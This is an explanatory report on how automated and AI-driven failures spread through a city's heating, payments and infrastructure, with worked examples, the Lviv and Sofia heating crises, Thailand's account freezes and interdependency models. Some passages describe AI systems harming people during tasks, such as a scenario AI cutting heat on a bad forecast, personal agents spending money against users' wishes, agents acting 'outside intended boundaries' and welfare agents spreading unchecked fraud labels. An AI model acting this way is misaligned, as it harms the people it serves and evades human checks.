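The interlocks in a substation don't react, because they protect the building from water that is too hot or at too high a pressure, and closed valves cause neither. The operators at the plant see demand fall, but this looks normal because the AI often cuts the heat to buildings for a few hours, and the software that plans the plant's output used the same forecast and predicted low demand. An ordinary thermometer on the control room wall would show the mistake.

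| Time | Indoor temperature without heaters | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 4 a.m. | 21 °C | The valves close in all 900 substations |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | 18 °C | Residents start to phone, and staff tell them to check their radiators |
| Wednesday, 2:30 p.m. | 16 °C | Engineers find the May forecast, and the supplier withdraws the update |
| Wednesday, 6 p.m. | 14.5 °C | The substations still do not respond, and technicians set out to restart them by hand |
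| Thursday, 12:30 a.m. | 12 °C | Technicians have restarted about a third of the substations |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | 7.6 °C in the last buildings | The last valves open |

The calls come late because the homes cool slowly, and the hot taps make it look as if the network is working. Finding the error takes until the afternoon. Withdrawing the update does not repair the substations, because the new software has also broken their connection to the control room. A technician needs 40 minutes per substation, including the drive, so 30 technicians need 20 hours to repair 900 substations. They start with the care homes, but for that the company needs to know which basements those substations are in.

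A smaller error might last longer. Suppose the update only dropped the minus sign, so that minus 10 °C became plus 10 °C. The AI would supply about 35% of the heat the homes need. The homes would cool to 16 °C after about 17 hours instead of 10.6, which would give the staff more time to act. But the radiators would be lukewarm, so fewer people would complain and the staff would have less reason to act.

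On Wednesday evening, people come home to rooms at 14.5 °C and plug in electric heaters. If each of the 45,000 homes runs one 2-kilowatt heater, the heaters draw 90 megawatts. That raises the city's usual evening load of 135 megawatts by two thirds, to 225 megawatts, which may be more than local cables and transformers can carry. Some homes have no heater and others have two, so the actual load could be higher or lower.

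A two-kilowatt heater supplies half the heat each home needs, so a home would eventually settle at 5.5 °C, about halfway between 21 °C and the temperature outside. By 12:30 a.m., a home with a heater is on average only 1.6 degrees warmer than it would be without one. A family that moves into one room with the heater and closes the door will be warmer.

### Lviv, January 2024

Sykhiv, an area of about 100,000 people in the western Ukrainian city of Lviv, lost its heating overnight in January 2024 after a cyberattack on the municipal heating company. LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reports that the failure shut down 324 of the points that supply buildings with heat, and that 175 were working again by the time of the city council's update that day. By the next morning, the company had restored heating to every house and hot water to 98% of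 them, according to the council's statement in UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored*.

BTW Media's *Hackers freeze 600 buildings in Lviv with 2 day heating outage*, which relies on the security company Dragos, reports a higher count of more than 600 apartment buildings and a longer outage of nearly 48 hours. One heating point may serve several buildings, which could explain the different counts. The difference in duration is harder to explain, and it matters because at minus 10 °C, homes like those in the example city would fall to about 11 °C in one day and 4 °C in two.

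On either account, Lviv recovered quickly for a network of that size. The reports mention no broken pipes, so the company could restart the heating points once it regained control of its equipment.

### Restarting a cold network

Cold buildings need extra heat to warm up again. This also raises electricity demand after a winter power cut, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. The model in *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* accounts for it by adding a fixed extra demand to each home for some hours after reconnection. If several areas warm up at once, they can overload the power lines.

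A heating plant's maximum output also limits how fast homes can warm up again. In the example city, 45,000 homes at 4 kilowatts each need 180 megawatts to stay at 21 °C. If the plant can produce 200 megawatts and all the homes are at 12 °C when the heat comes back, the cooling formula gives about 40 hours to reach 18 °C and 77 hours to reach 21 °C with the plant at full output. The homes took less than 21 hours to cool down. Milder weather or a full heat store would make reheating faster.

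Operators can restrict other services, such as hot water, to restore heating faster. In January 2026, Kyiv restricted hot water in some residential buildings after Russian attacks on its energy supply. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Hot water supply temporarily restricted in Kyiv*, the city administration said this was to free heat for restarting the heating system, which is difficult at low temperatures.

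Operators also raise the temperature and pressure in the pipes in steps, looking for leaks after each one, because raising them too quickly can damage the pipes. Steel expands as it warms, and a 100-metre pipe grows by about 6 centimetres when its temperature rises by 50 degrees. New pipes have room for this, but an old pipe that has rusted thin may crack at a weld or a bend. Refilling an empty section too fast can also burst it, just as it can burst a water main.

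To mend a broken pipe, crews have to close and drain the section, and afterwards they refill it under high pressure to test for leaks. According to Fakti.bg, this puts extra stress on worn pipes nearby, so one repair often causes the next rupture. A heating company could still need weeks to repair broken pipes after fixing its software.

### Sofia, November and December 2026

Sofia has reached that point without any fault in an AI system. In 2026, its municipal heating company, Toplofikatsia Sofia, found more than 500 leaks when it put the network back into service after its annual pre-winter maintenance, according to *Sofia Mayor and Municipal Council Chair Seek Urgent Meeting with Government* (2026) from BNT, Bulgaria's public broadcaster. The pipes were losing water faster than the company could replace it, so it lowered the operating pressure from 10 to 7.1 bar.

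That cut hit the higher parts of the city hardest. Pushing water up 60 metres, the height difference in the Sofia East district, takes about 6 bar of pressure. Ignoring friction, 10 bar at the bottom leaves 4 bar at the top, and 7.1 bar leaves only 1.1. A cut of less than a third at the plant can therefore remove almost three quarters of the pressure at the highest substations.

On 2 December, 733 of Sofia's 17,985 substations (4.1%) had no heat. Of these, 414 lacked enough pressure, 288 were cut off by breakdowns and 31 were closed for planned repairs (Vesti.bg, 2026). More than half had therefore lost heat because of damage elsewhere in the network. Two days later, 754 substations had no heat, 517 of them because of low pressure, even though crews had repaired 13 breakdowns the day before (24 Chasa, *13 аварии са отстранени, но абонатните станции без топлоподаване се увеличават*).

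The company cannot simply turn the pressure up again. BNT's *Над 72 аварии са отстранени, възобновено е топлоподаването към 537 абонатни станции* reports from the crisis meeting of 4 December that the company plans to repair many leaks in one neighbourhood at a time and then raise the pressure gradually. How much this helps will depend partly on how many new breaks appear as the pressure rises.

The pipes had been wearing out for years. Fakti.bg calculates that a network of about 1,000 kilometres, with pipes that last 30 years, needs at least 33 kilometres of new pipe a year. The company replaced 107 kilometres from 2010 to 2020. Even if the network is only slightly longer than 579 kilometres, as the Ministry of Energy's figure of "more than 579" allows, it would have needed about 19 kilometres a year. Fakti.bg's *The Army to Help with Heating System Failures in Sofia* reports 118 failures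 in 2024, 260 in 2025 and more than 500 breaks by November 2026.

Officials disagree about who had warning of this. Fakti.bg (2026) reports that the ministry wrote to the city in August about 377 leaks in the Sofia East district that the company had found but not repaired, and asked for a plan by 24 August. Tsvetomir Petrov, who chairs the municipal council, says the summer's letters were mainly about the company's debts. Prosecutors have opened an inquiry, and the army has begun to lend excavators, trucks and generators.

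Schools in Sofia switch to distance learning when their rooms are below 18 °C. On the morning of 30 November, classrooms at one school were between 15.6 and 17.1 °C, according to Fakti.bg's *11 schools in Sofia are experiencing heating problems*. At another, hot water from a burst pipe injured three children. Fakti.bg's *11 schools in Sofia have heating problems* reports that on 3 December the city still counted eleven schools with disrupted heating, nine of them because of the network. Fakti.bg's *Without Heating and Hot Water* puts the number at more than 20. Some schools closed for a day or two, and others shortened lessons or taught online.

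The student dormitories fared worse. BNT reported on 26 November that 7,000 students had no heating, another 1,510 had too little, and 7,800 had no hot water. Some buildings were at 15 °C. Students told the broadcaster bTV that their rooms were at 10 to 11 °C, and one could not heat hers to a normal temperature with a 2-kilowatt heater, according to Standart's *Студентски град посрещна снежната стихия без парно и топла вода*. Sofia University and the University of National and World Economy moved much or all of their teaching online until 23 December, according to Fakti.bg's *Cold weather and lack of heating close schools and universities* (2026).

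The crisis also raised electricity use as people plugged in electric heaters. Between 27 November and 1 December, Sofia's average electricity load rose from 742 to 980 megawatts, partly because of colder weather, according to Fakti.bg's *Record electricity load reaches 7,706 megawatts*. Dimitar Zarchev, head of the national grid's dispatch centre, cites studies showing that if district heating in Sofia stopped altogether, the country would need another 700 to 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

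Rumen Radev, a former energy minister who shares his name with the prime minister, estimates the extra load so far at about 500 megawatts. In Fakti.bg's *Rumen Radev*, he says nearly half of the company's customers now heat wholly or partly with electricity. This is one man's estimate, and the 500 megawatts is more than twice the rise that the electricity company measured, though people may have started using heaters well before 27 November. If he is even roughly right, heaters have spread far beyond the 4% of substations without heat, into homes where the radiators are only lukewarm. In the example city, too, people whose heating had just come back on would probably leave their heaters running.

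Some dormitories have wiring that was never meant for many heaters, which limits how much heating students can use, although the electricity company says it can deliver the agreed power to the buildings (Fakti.bg, 2026). Some blocks in the student district lost electricity on two evenings, and the cause is not yet known. The heating company expects no significant improvement there before mid-January 2027.

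## How automated decisions and outages cut people off from their money

A household without water or heat can buy bottled water or an electric heater if its payments go through. Payments can fail in two ways. In an outage, the systems of a bank or payment network stop working and all its customers lose access at once, usually for a few hours. In an automated block, software freezes one customer's account or refuses that customer's payments, and undoing this can take days or weeks.

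### From the account to the shop

Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's ledger, a database of how much the bank owes each customer. Spending the money changes that entry, which takes several companies' computers when a customer pays in a shop.

A card payment starts at the shop's terminal, which reads the card and sends a request to the shop's payment company. That company forwards the request over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank. The bank's software checks that the card is valid, that the account holds enough money and that the payment does not look like fraud. The approval or refusal returns by the same route, normally within a few seconds. The money moves later, when the banks settle their accounts with each other.

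In an instant payment, the customer starts the transaction by scanning a QR code at the till with a banking app. The customer's bank checks the balance and the fraud risk, then sends the money over an instant-payment network to the shop's account, where it arrives within seconds. A market trader needs only a phone and a bank account to be paid this way, not a terminal. But the sale depends on both the customer's account and the trader's, and a block on either one can stop it.

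Paying with banknotes doesn't require a ledger, a fraud check or a network. But most people get their notes from cash machines, which pay out only after the bank's systems approve the withdrawal. If the bank has an outage or blocks an account, the customer can't withdraw cash and can use only the notes they already have.

### Outages and blocks compared

| | Outage | Automated block |
|---|---|---|
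| Who loses access | Everyone who uses the bank or network | The people the software flags |
| How long it lasts | Usually hours, sometimes days | Until someone clears the case |
| How the bank finds out | Alarms and a flood of calls | One complaint at a time |
| Who can help | Only people with cash or another bank | Any relative or neighbour with money |
| What ends it | One repair restores everyone | Staff usually review each customer separately |

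Official figures on outages are better than those on blocks. Barclays customers in Britain had trouble paying for three days from the January 2025 payday, according to Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems crashed for over 800 hours in last two years*. Parliament's Treasury Committee then asked nine banks and building societies for their records. BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* reports that they had 158 incidents and at least 803 hours of outages between January 2023 and February 2025.

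Those hours add up to 33 days across all nine banks, so no customer was cut off for that long. The average bank had about 18 incidents of five hours each, a total of 89 hours in just over two years, or roughly 0.5% of the time. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025) reports that the committee had asked about failures that stopped customers from using the banks' services, so an incident in the count may not have stopped every kind of payment.

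But the figures leave out the January outage at Barclays and one at Lloyds a month later, both of which fell on payday for many people. On the first day of the Barclays outage, more than half of online payments failed. One family in Leicestershire could not complete a house move and spent three nights with a relative and in a hotel. Barclays blamed a software problem and ruled out a cyberattack. It expected to pay customers between £5 million and £7.5 million for inconvenience or distress.

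Outages can also start in the systems banks use to settle with each other. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says the Bank of England's settlement system was down for about nine hours in 2014, after a reconfiguration exposed an unnoticed design defect. The European Central Bank had an outage in February 2025. ICAEW also lists the causes of outages that Britain's financial regulator found in 2018, including badly managed changes, failures at suppliers, faulty software and hardware, human error and cyberattacks. None of these causes depends on AI, and the software bug that disrupted JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 would fit among them.

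### Where AI decides today

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, has published the widest official surveys. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws partly on 28 replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It reports that financial firms appeared to make limited use of generative AI in critical functions, but that the authorities' monitoring was at an early stage and they did not agree on a definition of AI. The number of AI systems that can stop a payment is therefore unknown.

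Fraud detection is the main exception to this caution, and it mostly uses older kinds of machine learning. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), banks and payment companies of all sizes widely use such models to prevent payment fraud. The models score transactions in real time, and a shopper at a till cannot wait for an employee to review the score, so software has to approve the payment, refuse it or ask for more proof. If it refuses without a person's approval, the fraud check is an autonomous AI system, even if the bank has never called it one.

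The FSB also describes a large international bank that gives an AI agent a less direct role. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, from card payments to app use. The agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, though the report does not give the number of honest customers the new rules stopped.

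Unlike an analyst who approves single payments, an analyst who approves a rule accepts thousands of future refusals without seeing any of them. For example, a rule that treats a first payment to a foreign seller as suspicious could stop a student from buying a train ticket abroad, and the analyst would not see the case.

Identity checks can also lead to frozen accounts. Criminals sometimes open many accounts from one room, so a digital bank in the same report compares the backgrounds of customers' selfies to find who controls mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money. But people who live in the same hostel might also take their selfies against the same wall. The system flags matches for investigation, so the harm would depend on whether the bank freezes accounts before or after someone reviews the match.

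Credit decisions cut people off more slowly. Several banks use models to approve or decline new credit cards and requests for a higher limit. A customer who is refused keeps the money they already have, but a household that buys its food on credit in the last week of the month will run short.

AI can also make it harder for blocked customers to reach staff who could help. Chatbots answer routine questions and reduce banks' reliance on call centres, and some firms are experimenting with language models that sort complaints by urgency. Both normally save time, but after a faulty update, a bank would have thousands of urgent callers and fewer staff to answer them. A model trained on ordinary complaints might also rate "my card doesn't work" as minor.

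However, the FSB says authorities have noted fewer false alarms and fewer missed frauds where firms use AI to detect financial crime. Replacing a good model with crude rules could therefore block more innocent people. The FSB also warns that a model's performance can get worse when its version changes, and that returning to the old version can be difficult or impossible for some forms of AI.

In 2026 OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents that can spend from their users' accounts, so automated decisions now happen on the customer's side as well as the bank's. Banks' fraud models were trained on the habits of human shoppers, and they may flag an agent's purchase from an unfamiliar shop at 3 a.m. as theft. The bank could then freeze the customer's account even though the agent did exactly what it was told. If the bank relaxes the model to let agents through, thieves may get through as well.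 An agent could also spend the rent money on something its user did not want, and the bank would have no reason to stop the payment because it would be validly authorized.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It drops a line from the June draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries" and disrupt connected systems. The same report counts not adopting AI as a risk, because a firm without it may be worse at detecting cyberattacks.

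### A fraud model in the example city

Suppose all 150,000 account holders in the example city use banks that rent the same fraud model. On Tuesday night the supplier installs a new version, which scans every account and freezes those it flags. All the figures here are invented except the number of account holders.

Of the 150,000 people, 150 (0.1%) are fraudsters. The model catches 135 of them (90%). It also wrongly flags 1% of the 149,850 honest customers, or about 1,499 people. By Wednesday morning it has blocked about 1,634 people, and 92% of them have done nothing wrong.

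The supplier could truthfully say that its model is right about 99% of honest customers. The trouble is that there are 999 honest customers for every fraudster, so a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the fraudsters. The share of blocked people who are guilty is:

guilty share = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + e × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of fraudsters in the population, c is the share of fraudsters the model catches, and e is the error rate among honest people. With p = 0.001, c = 0.9 and e = 0.01, 8.3% of the people blocked are fraudsters. Catching every fraudster would add only 15 people to those blocked and barely change that percentage, which depends far more on e.

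If the bank's staff can review 300 cases a day, the results are:

| Error rate among honest customers | Innocent people blocked | Everyone blocked | Innocent share | Days to review all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 | 285 | 53% | 1 |
| 1% | 1,499 | 1,634 | 92% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 7,493 | 7,628 | 98% | 25.4 |

The Dutch central bank's advice on cash is meant to cover 72 hours. If staff worked in random order, about 670 innocent people would still be waiting after three days at a 1% error rate, and about 6,600 at a 5% error rate.

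Whether the block is worse than an outage depends on what one counts. In a four-hour outage, all 150,000 people together lose 25,000 customer-days of access. With the block at a 1% error rate, honest customers lose about 4,100 customer-days, because each waits 2.7 days on average. At 5%, they lose about 95,000. The 1% block is much milder than the outage when measured in customer-days, but some of the blocked people would be without money for most of a week, whereas hardly anyone goes hungry in four hours.

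The calculation also assumes that the model makes its mistakes only once. If it keeps scanning, the 300 reviews a day can keep up only if it flags no more than 0.2% of account holders daily. At 0.3%, 450 new cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 150. After a month, 4,500 people are waiting, and the next person flagged will wait 15 days.

Suppose a couple with a seven-year-old child has a single joint account, rents a flat with a gas boiler and pays for gas and electricity through a prepaid meter. Last week they sold their old car to a stranger, and the model treats the large payment as a sign of a mule account.

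On Wednesday at 8 a.m. the supermarket's terminal declines their card. They have €40 in cash, but the Dutch advice suggests €170 for a family of three. They spend €25 of it on food. The meter has €14 of credit left, and at minus 10 °C the flat uses €12 a day, so the credit runs out at noon on Thursday. They spend their last €15 on a top-up at a corner shop, and that credit lasts until 6 p.m. on Friday.

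Their wages are paid into the frozen account on Friday, but the rent due that day cannot be paid from it. The boiler stops that evening, and if the flat cools like the homes on the district heating network, it will reach 16 °C before dawn on Saturday. A supplier that lends emergency credit, or does not disconnect customers at night, would delay the loss of heating by about a day.

If the couple are last in the queue, a reviewer reaches them on Monday, or on the following Wednesday if the reviewers do not work at weekends. The bank then restores the account within minutes, but the landlord has already sent a reminder with a late fee.

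Most blocked people would fare better, because someone close to them could lend them money. Suppose 60,000 of the city's homes have two account holders and 30,000 have one. At the 1% error rate, about 300 of the innocent people blocked would be the only account holder at home. Couples with a joint account are no better protected than these 300 people.

A jump from a few dozen flags a day to 1,634 overnight suggests that the cause is a change in the model rather than in customers' behaviour. While it reviews the cases, the bank could withdraw the new version and let every blocked person spend up to €50 a day. Even if all 135 fraudsters took the full amount, they would get €6,750 a day in total. Rules against money laundering may prevent this, because they sometimes require a bank to hold suspicious money without telling the customer why.

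### Thailand's account freezes, September 2025

In Thailand, where many people pay by QR code, a crackdown on fraud caught ordinary people. The Bank of Thailand, the central bank, said police and banks had widened their tracing of money from mule accounts, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). The central bank said this affected only accounts that had received money from mule accounts. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that these included the accounts of thousands of innocent people, among them merchants, small business owners and workers.

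None of these reports says that AI chose which accounts to freeze. The freezes show how people are affected when a rule for spotting fraud is too broad, and the effects would be the same if a model had applied the rule.

Tracing suspect money quickly reaches innocent people because recipients pass money on to others. If each account passes money to five others (an invented figure), following a mule account's money one step leads to five accounts, and following it three steps leads to 155 in total. Traders are especially exposed because they accept money from strangers all day. If one payment in 1,000 comes from a suspect account, a stallholder who takes 100 payments a day has a 9.5% chance of receiving one in a day and about 50% over a week.

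Officials and customers described the freezes in Thailand differently. The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) quotes the digital ministry's permanent secretary as saying that banks suspended only money from suspect accounts and that other transactions were unaffected. But Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) reports that some people could not use their accounts at all and others saw a negative balance. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025), which summarises the central bank's statement, also mentions negative balances.

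Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose a trader receives 5,000 baht from a suspect account, spends 4,000 on stock and has 1,000 left. If the bank then suspends the 5,000 baht, the balance shows as minus 4,000. The bank has suspended only the suspect money, but the trader has nothing to spend.

Some merchants put up "cash only" signs, and people whose accounts had not been frozen began withdrawing cash in case theirs were next. In January 2026 the Bank of Thailand attributed unusually high withdrawals in September 2025 to this worry, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). This was a logical dependency, because the QR network was running normally but people had stopped trusting it.

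Other traders felt they had no choice but to accept bank transfers, including vendors at a market in Chiang Mai who told Chiang Mai Citylife that they could not sell their goods otherwise (*Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks*, 2025). One worried that a payment might come from a mule account but expected most customers to have no cash on them. A customer without cash cannot buy from a trader who refuses QR codes, even if neither of their accounts is frozen.

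Within days, the banks pledged to unfreeze innocent people's accounts in four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days, and to build a system that would unfreeze accounts without waiting for a complaint, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Senate committees also made proposals, as The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025) reports. The central bank's guidelines on digital fraud took effect on 17 December. It had issued a draft in March, six months before the freezes, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025).

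A one-day limit would be hard to meet in the example city. If each reviewer handles 20 cases a day, the bank has 15 reviewers and would need 82 to clear the 1,634 cases in a day, or 382 at a 5% error rate. Banks can only meet such a deadline by blocking fewer people or by lifting most blocks automatically.

### When several services share a judgement

Darius and colleagues, whose smart-grid scenario had trading agents copying each other, also describe how AI agents might cut a person off from several services, not only a bank account. In their example of a welfare state, government agents check applications, pay benefits and look for fraud, while citizens' own agents apply on their behalf.

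When someone submits an application, a government AI agent estimates the risk of fraud from facts such as the applicant's postcode and household size, which can stand in for ethnicity or poverty even if the law forbids using those directly. The agent labels the applicant "high risk" and passes the label to other authorities, such as the tax office and the employment service, without the data behind it or any indication of how often such labels are wrong.

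The other authorities' agents have learned from similar data, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and each agreement looks like independent confirmation. The applicant faces more requests for documents, slower payments and home inspections. Inspectors find more irregularities among the people they inspect most, which seems to confirm the label. Some people stop applying, and the agents treat the drop in applications as a drop in need. The remaining human supervisors have too many cases to question the result. Darius and colleagues describe the harm as the unjust denial of resources such as benefits, housing or work.

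Real systems support the early part of this chain. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined official records to flag possible welfare and tax fraud, and it operated only in poor districts. Other agencies could receive its risk assessments, and the people concerned were not told about them. SyRI therefore shows that a hidden label can spread, although it was not a group of agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt demands to welfare recipients, supports the claim that such systems destroy trust. A royal commission called it "neither fair nor legal". Because Robodebt was a single scheme, it is not evidence that authorities copy one another's judgements.

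The step from one label to a general consensus is conjecture, based on theory and on experiments in which artificial agents develop shared habits. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents, call their analysis "explicitly prospective" and do not claim the outcome is inevitable. They do not estimate how many people it would affect. The feedback loop has some support from finance, where the FSB warns that biased decisions by a bank's AI create new data that can entrench the bias.

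In the example city, it matters a lot whether the judgements are independent. Suppose the benefits office and a letting agency each check the same 150,000 people with a model that has the bank's catch rate and 1% error rate. If the models err independently, the bank and the benefits office would both block about 15 innocent people, and there is about a 15% chance that any innocent person would be blocked by all three. Two flags would also be good evidence of fraud, because 89% of the people flagged twice would be fraudsters.

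If the benefits office and the agency simply adopt the bank's label, all 1,499 innocent people lose their account, their benefits and their chance of a new flat. Although three organisations now agree, only 8.3% of the people flagged are guilty, the same share as when only the bank had checked. Real systems would probably fall somewhere between this and fully independent checks. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, teams of agents usually withstood one member's false fact when the others had accurate material to work from. An office has such material if it opens the applicant's own file, but not if it receives only the words "high risk".

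## How failure in one service reaches the others

The example city has so far lost one service at a time. The homes without water still had electric light, and the homes without district heating could plug in heaters. Only the family with the frozen bank account lost a second service, because they could no longer top up their gas meter. A failure does more harm when it also cuts off what people would use to get by or what repair crews need.

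### Which services depend on each other

| Pair | What the first needs from the second | What the second needs from the first | Both ways within days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data networks and power | Electricity for phone masts and data centres | Readings and commands for running the grid | Yes |
| Heating and power | Electricity for pumps and controllers | Electricity from plants that generate it, and warm homes where nobody plugs in a heater | Yes |
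| Water and power | Electricity for pumps | Cooling water for some power stations | In some places |
| Water and data networks | Readings from distant tanks and pumps | Cooling water for some data centres | In some places |
| Water and heating | Warm buildings, so that pipes do not freeze | Water to top up the heating pipes | Yes, but slowly |
| Heating and data networks | Forecasts and commands for substations | Nothing urgent | No |
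| Payments and power | Electricity for terminals, cash machines and bank computers | Income from bills | No |
| Payments and data networks | Connections for approving payments | Income from bills | No |

Whether a two-way link matters in an emergency depends on how quickly a failure in one service affects the other. An electricity supplier can wait weeks for customers to pay, but a card terminal without a battery stops working as soon as the power goes out. Water and heating companies also need payment services only to collect bills, and American Water kept supplying water through a week without billing.

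Power and data networks each appear in half the rows. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls electricity and information technology "escalation hubs", through which an initial AI failure could spread far beyond its origin. This agrees with the incidents that Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite, most of which started in those two sectors.

When services depend on each other, a failure can also slow repairs. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, describe how power cuts during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 made it harder to remove flood water in the United States. Fuel also ran short, which delayed emergency vehicles and the work of restoring power. Carhart and colleagues argue that most traditional methods miss such loops because they follow a single chain from cause to effect.

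### The inoperability model

The inoperability input-output model puts numbers on these links. Yacov Haimes, Joost Santos and other researchers at the University of Virginia based it on the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who described how much each industry buys from the others. Inoperability, written q, is the share of its normal function that a service has lost, from 0 to 1. The model is:

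q = Aq + c

Here q lists the losses of all the services, c lists the initial shock to each, and A contains the dependencies between them. If the entry for water's dependence on power is 0.3, a total loss of power reduces the water service's function by 30%. q appears on both sides of the equation because one service's loss depends on the losses of others, which may in turn depend on its own.

Suppose that a fault takes away 80% of a city's heating. Power depends on heating by 0.1, and heating, payments and water depend on power by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 (all invented figures). The model then becomes four equations:

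heating = 0.8 + 0.6 × power

power = 0.1 × heating

payments = 0.5 × power

water = 0.3 × power

The loss of heating first causes power to lose 8% of its function. As a result, heating loses another 4.8%, which causes power to lose another 0.48%, and so on. Each round of losses is 6% as large as the one before, so the losses soon level off. The total for heating is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.06), or about 85%. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives the general solution, q = (I − A)⁻¹c in this notation, where I is the identity matrix. This solution holds only if the effects shrink with each round.

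The same shock does far more damage if it hits power first:

| Service | Loss if heating takes the 80% shock | Loss if power takes the 80% shock |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 85% | 51% |
| Power | 8.5% | 85% |
| Payments | 4% | 43% |
| Water | 2.6% | 26% |

The results depend on the accuracy of the entries in A. According to Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, these come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's records of transactions between industries. But a waterworks may spend only a small part of its budget on electricity and still be unable to pump without it, so an entry based on spending can be far too low. Economists also use the model in the opposite direction from the one that matters to a household. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) applies it to the upstream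 losses of a power outage, which fall on the industries that supply the damaged industry.

### Thresholds and buffers

The model is linear, so halving the shock always halves the damage. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, an early paper on the method, treats the linear version as a first-order approximation. Electricity networks aren't linear, because a cable carries its load normally until a protective switch disconnects it.

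Suppose the example city's electricity network has 20 areas of 4,500 homes, and ten of the areas use district heating. Each area normally draws 6.75 megawatts on a winter evening, and its switches cut the power at 8.75. The spare 2 megawatts can run 1,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts, enough for about 22% of the area's homes. If a heating fault leaves 20% of the homes in each of the ten areas cold and each cold home plugs in a heater, nobody loses power. If it leaves 25% cold, all ten areas lose power, and they make up half the city's normal load. In the linear model, the electricity network would lose 2.1% of its function in the smaller fault and 2.7% in the larger.

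The model also errs by leaving out buffers such as stored water. With its figure of 0.3, a complete power cut immediately cuts water service by 30%, and the loss never grows. In the example city, a waterworks with full tanks but no backup power would maintain full service for twelve hours and then lose all of it. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that the basic model gives averages, with no detail about place or recovery over time.

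The researchers later added a dynamic version, in which each service moves towards its final loss at its own speed. If water closes a tenth of the remaining gap every hour (an invented rate), it has lost 14% of its function after six hours without power and 22% after twelve. Both figures are still wrong, because a water tank prevents any loss until it runs out and then gives no further protection.

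*Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) lets the dependencies between networks change with each network's condition, and applies this to linked power and water networks. An engineer could use such a method to model a water supply that barely depends on power while its tanks are full and depends on it entirely once they are empty. Hoff (2023), in *A Proposal for Infrastructure Adaptation and Cascading Failures for Black Swans*, instead simulated the equipment itself, using realistic but fictional power and water networks for Phoenix, Arizona, to model power failures that spread to the water supply. Simulating the equipment takes far more data than a table of coefficients.

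### When two networks collapse together

The physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues concluded in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in Nature in 2010) that linked networks can fail suddenly and completely. They studied two networks of points, or nodes, joined by random links. The nodes could be power stations in one network and the computers that control them in the other. Each node needs a partner in the other network and works only while it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own.

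Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second. The second network then breaks into pieces, and the nodes cut off from its main cluster disable their own partners in the first. This continues until no more nodes fail. If both networks have an average of z links per node, the share S that still works satisfies this equation:

S = (1 − e^(−zS))²

A working cluster can exist only when z, the average number of links per node, is at least 2.4554. At that value the cluster contains about 51% of the nodes, and just below it there is no working cluster (S = 0). In a single random network, the main cluster instead shrinks gradually and disappears when the average falls to one link per node.

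For example, suppose that each node starts with four links on average. By the formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues, if the linked pair loses 38% of its nodes at random, about 37% of the original nodes still work, but if it loses 39%, none do. A single network that lost 39% would still have about 54% of its original nodes connected. The researchers also found that a few highly connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, make a linked pair more vulnerable, because a hub can depend on a node in the other network that has few links.

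Utilities usually connect a pumping station to its neighbours rather than to stations chosen at random. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, confirmed the sudden collapse for random networks but not for grids in which each node connects only to nearby ones. A linked pair of these grids failed even more gradually than a single grid, though it took less damage to make it fail.

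*Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) found that the collapse is also gradual when the two networks share most of their connections. A city that lays its power and data cables along the same streets would be closer to this case. But a single flood or digging accident could then damage both networks, a risk that removing nodes at random does not account for.

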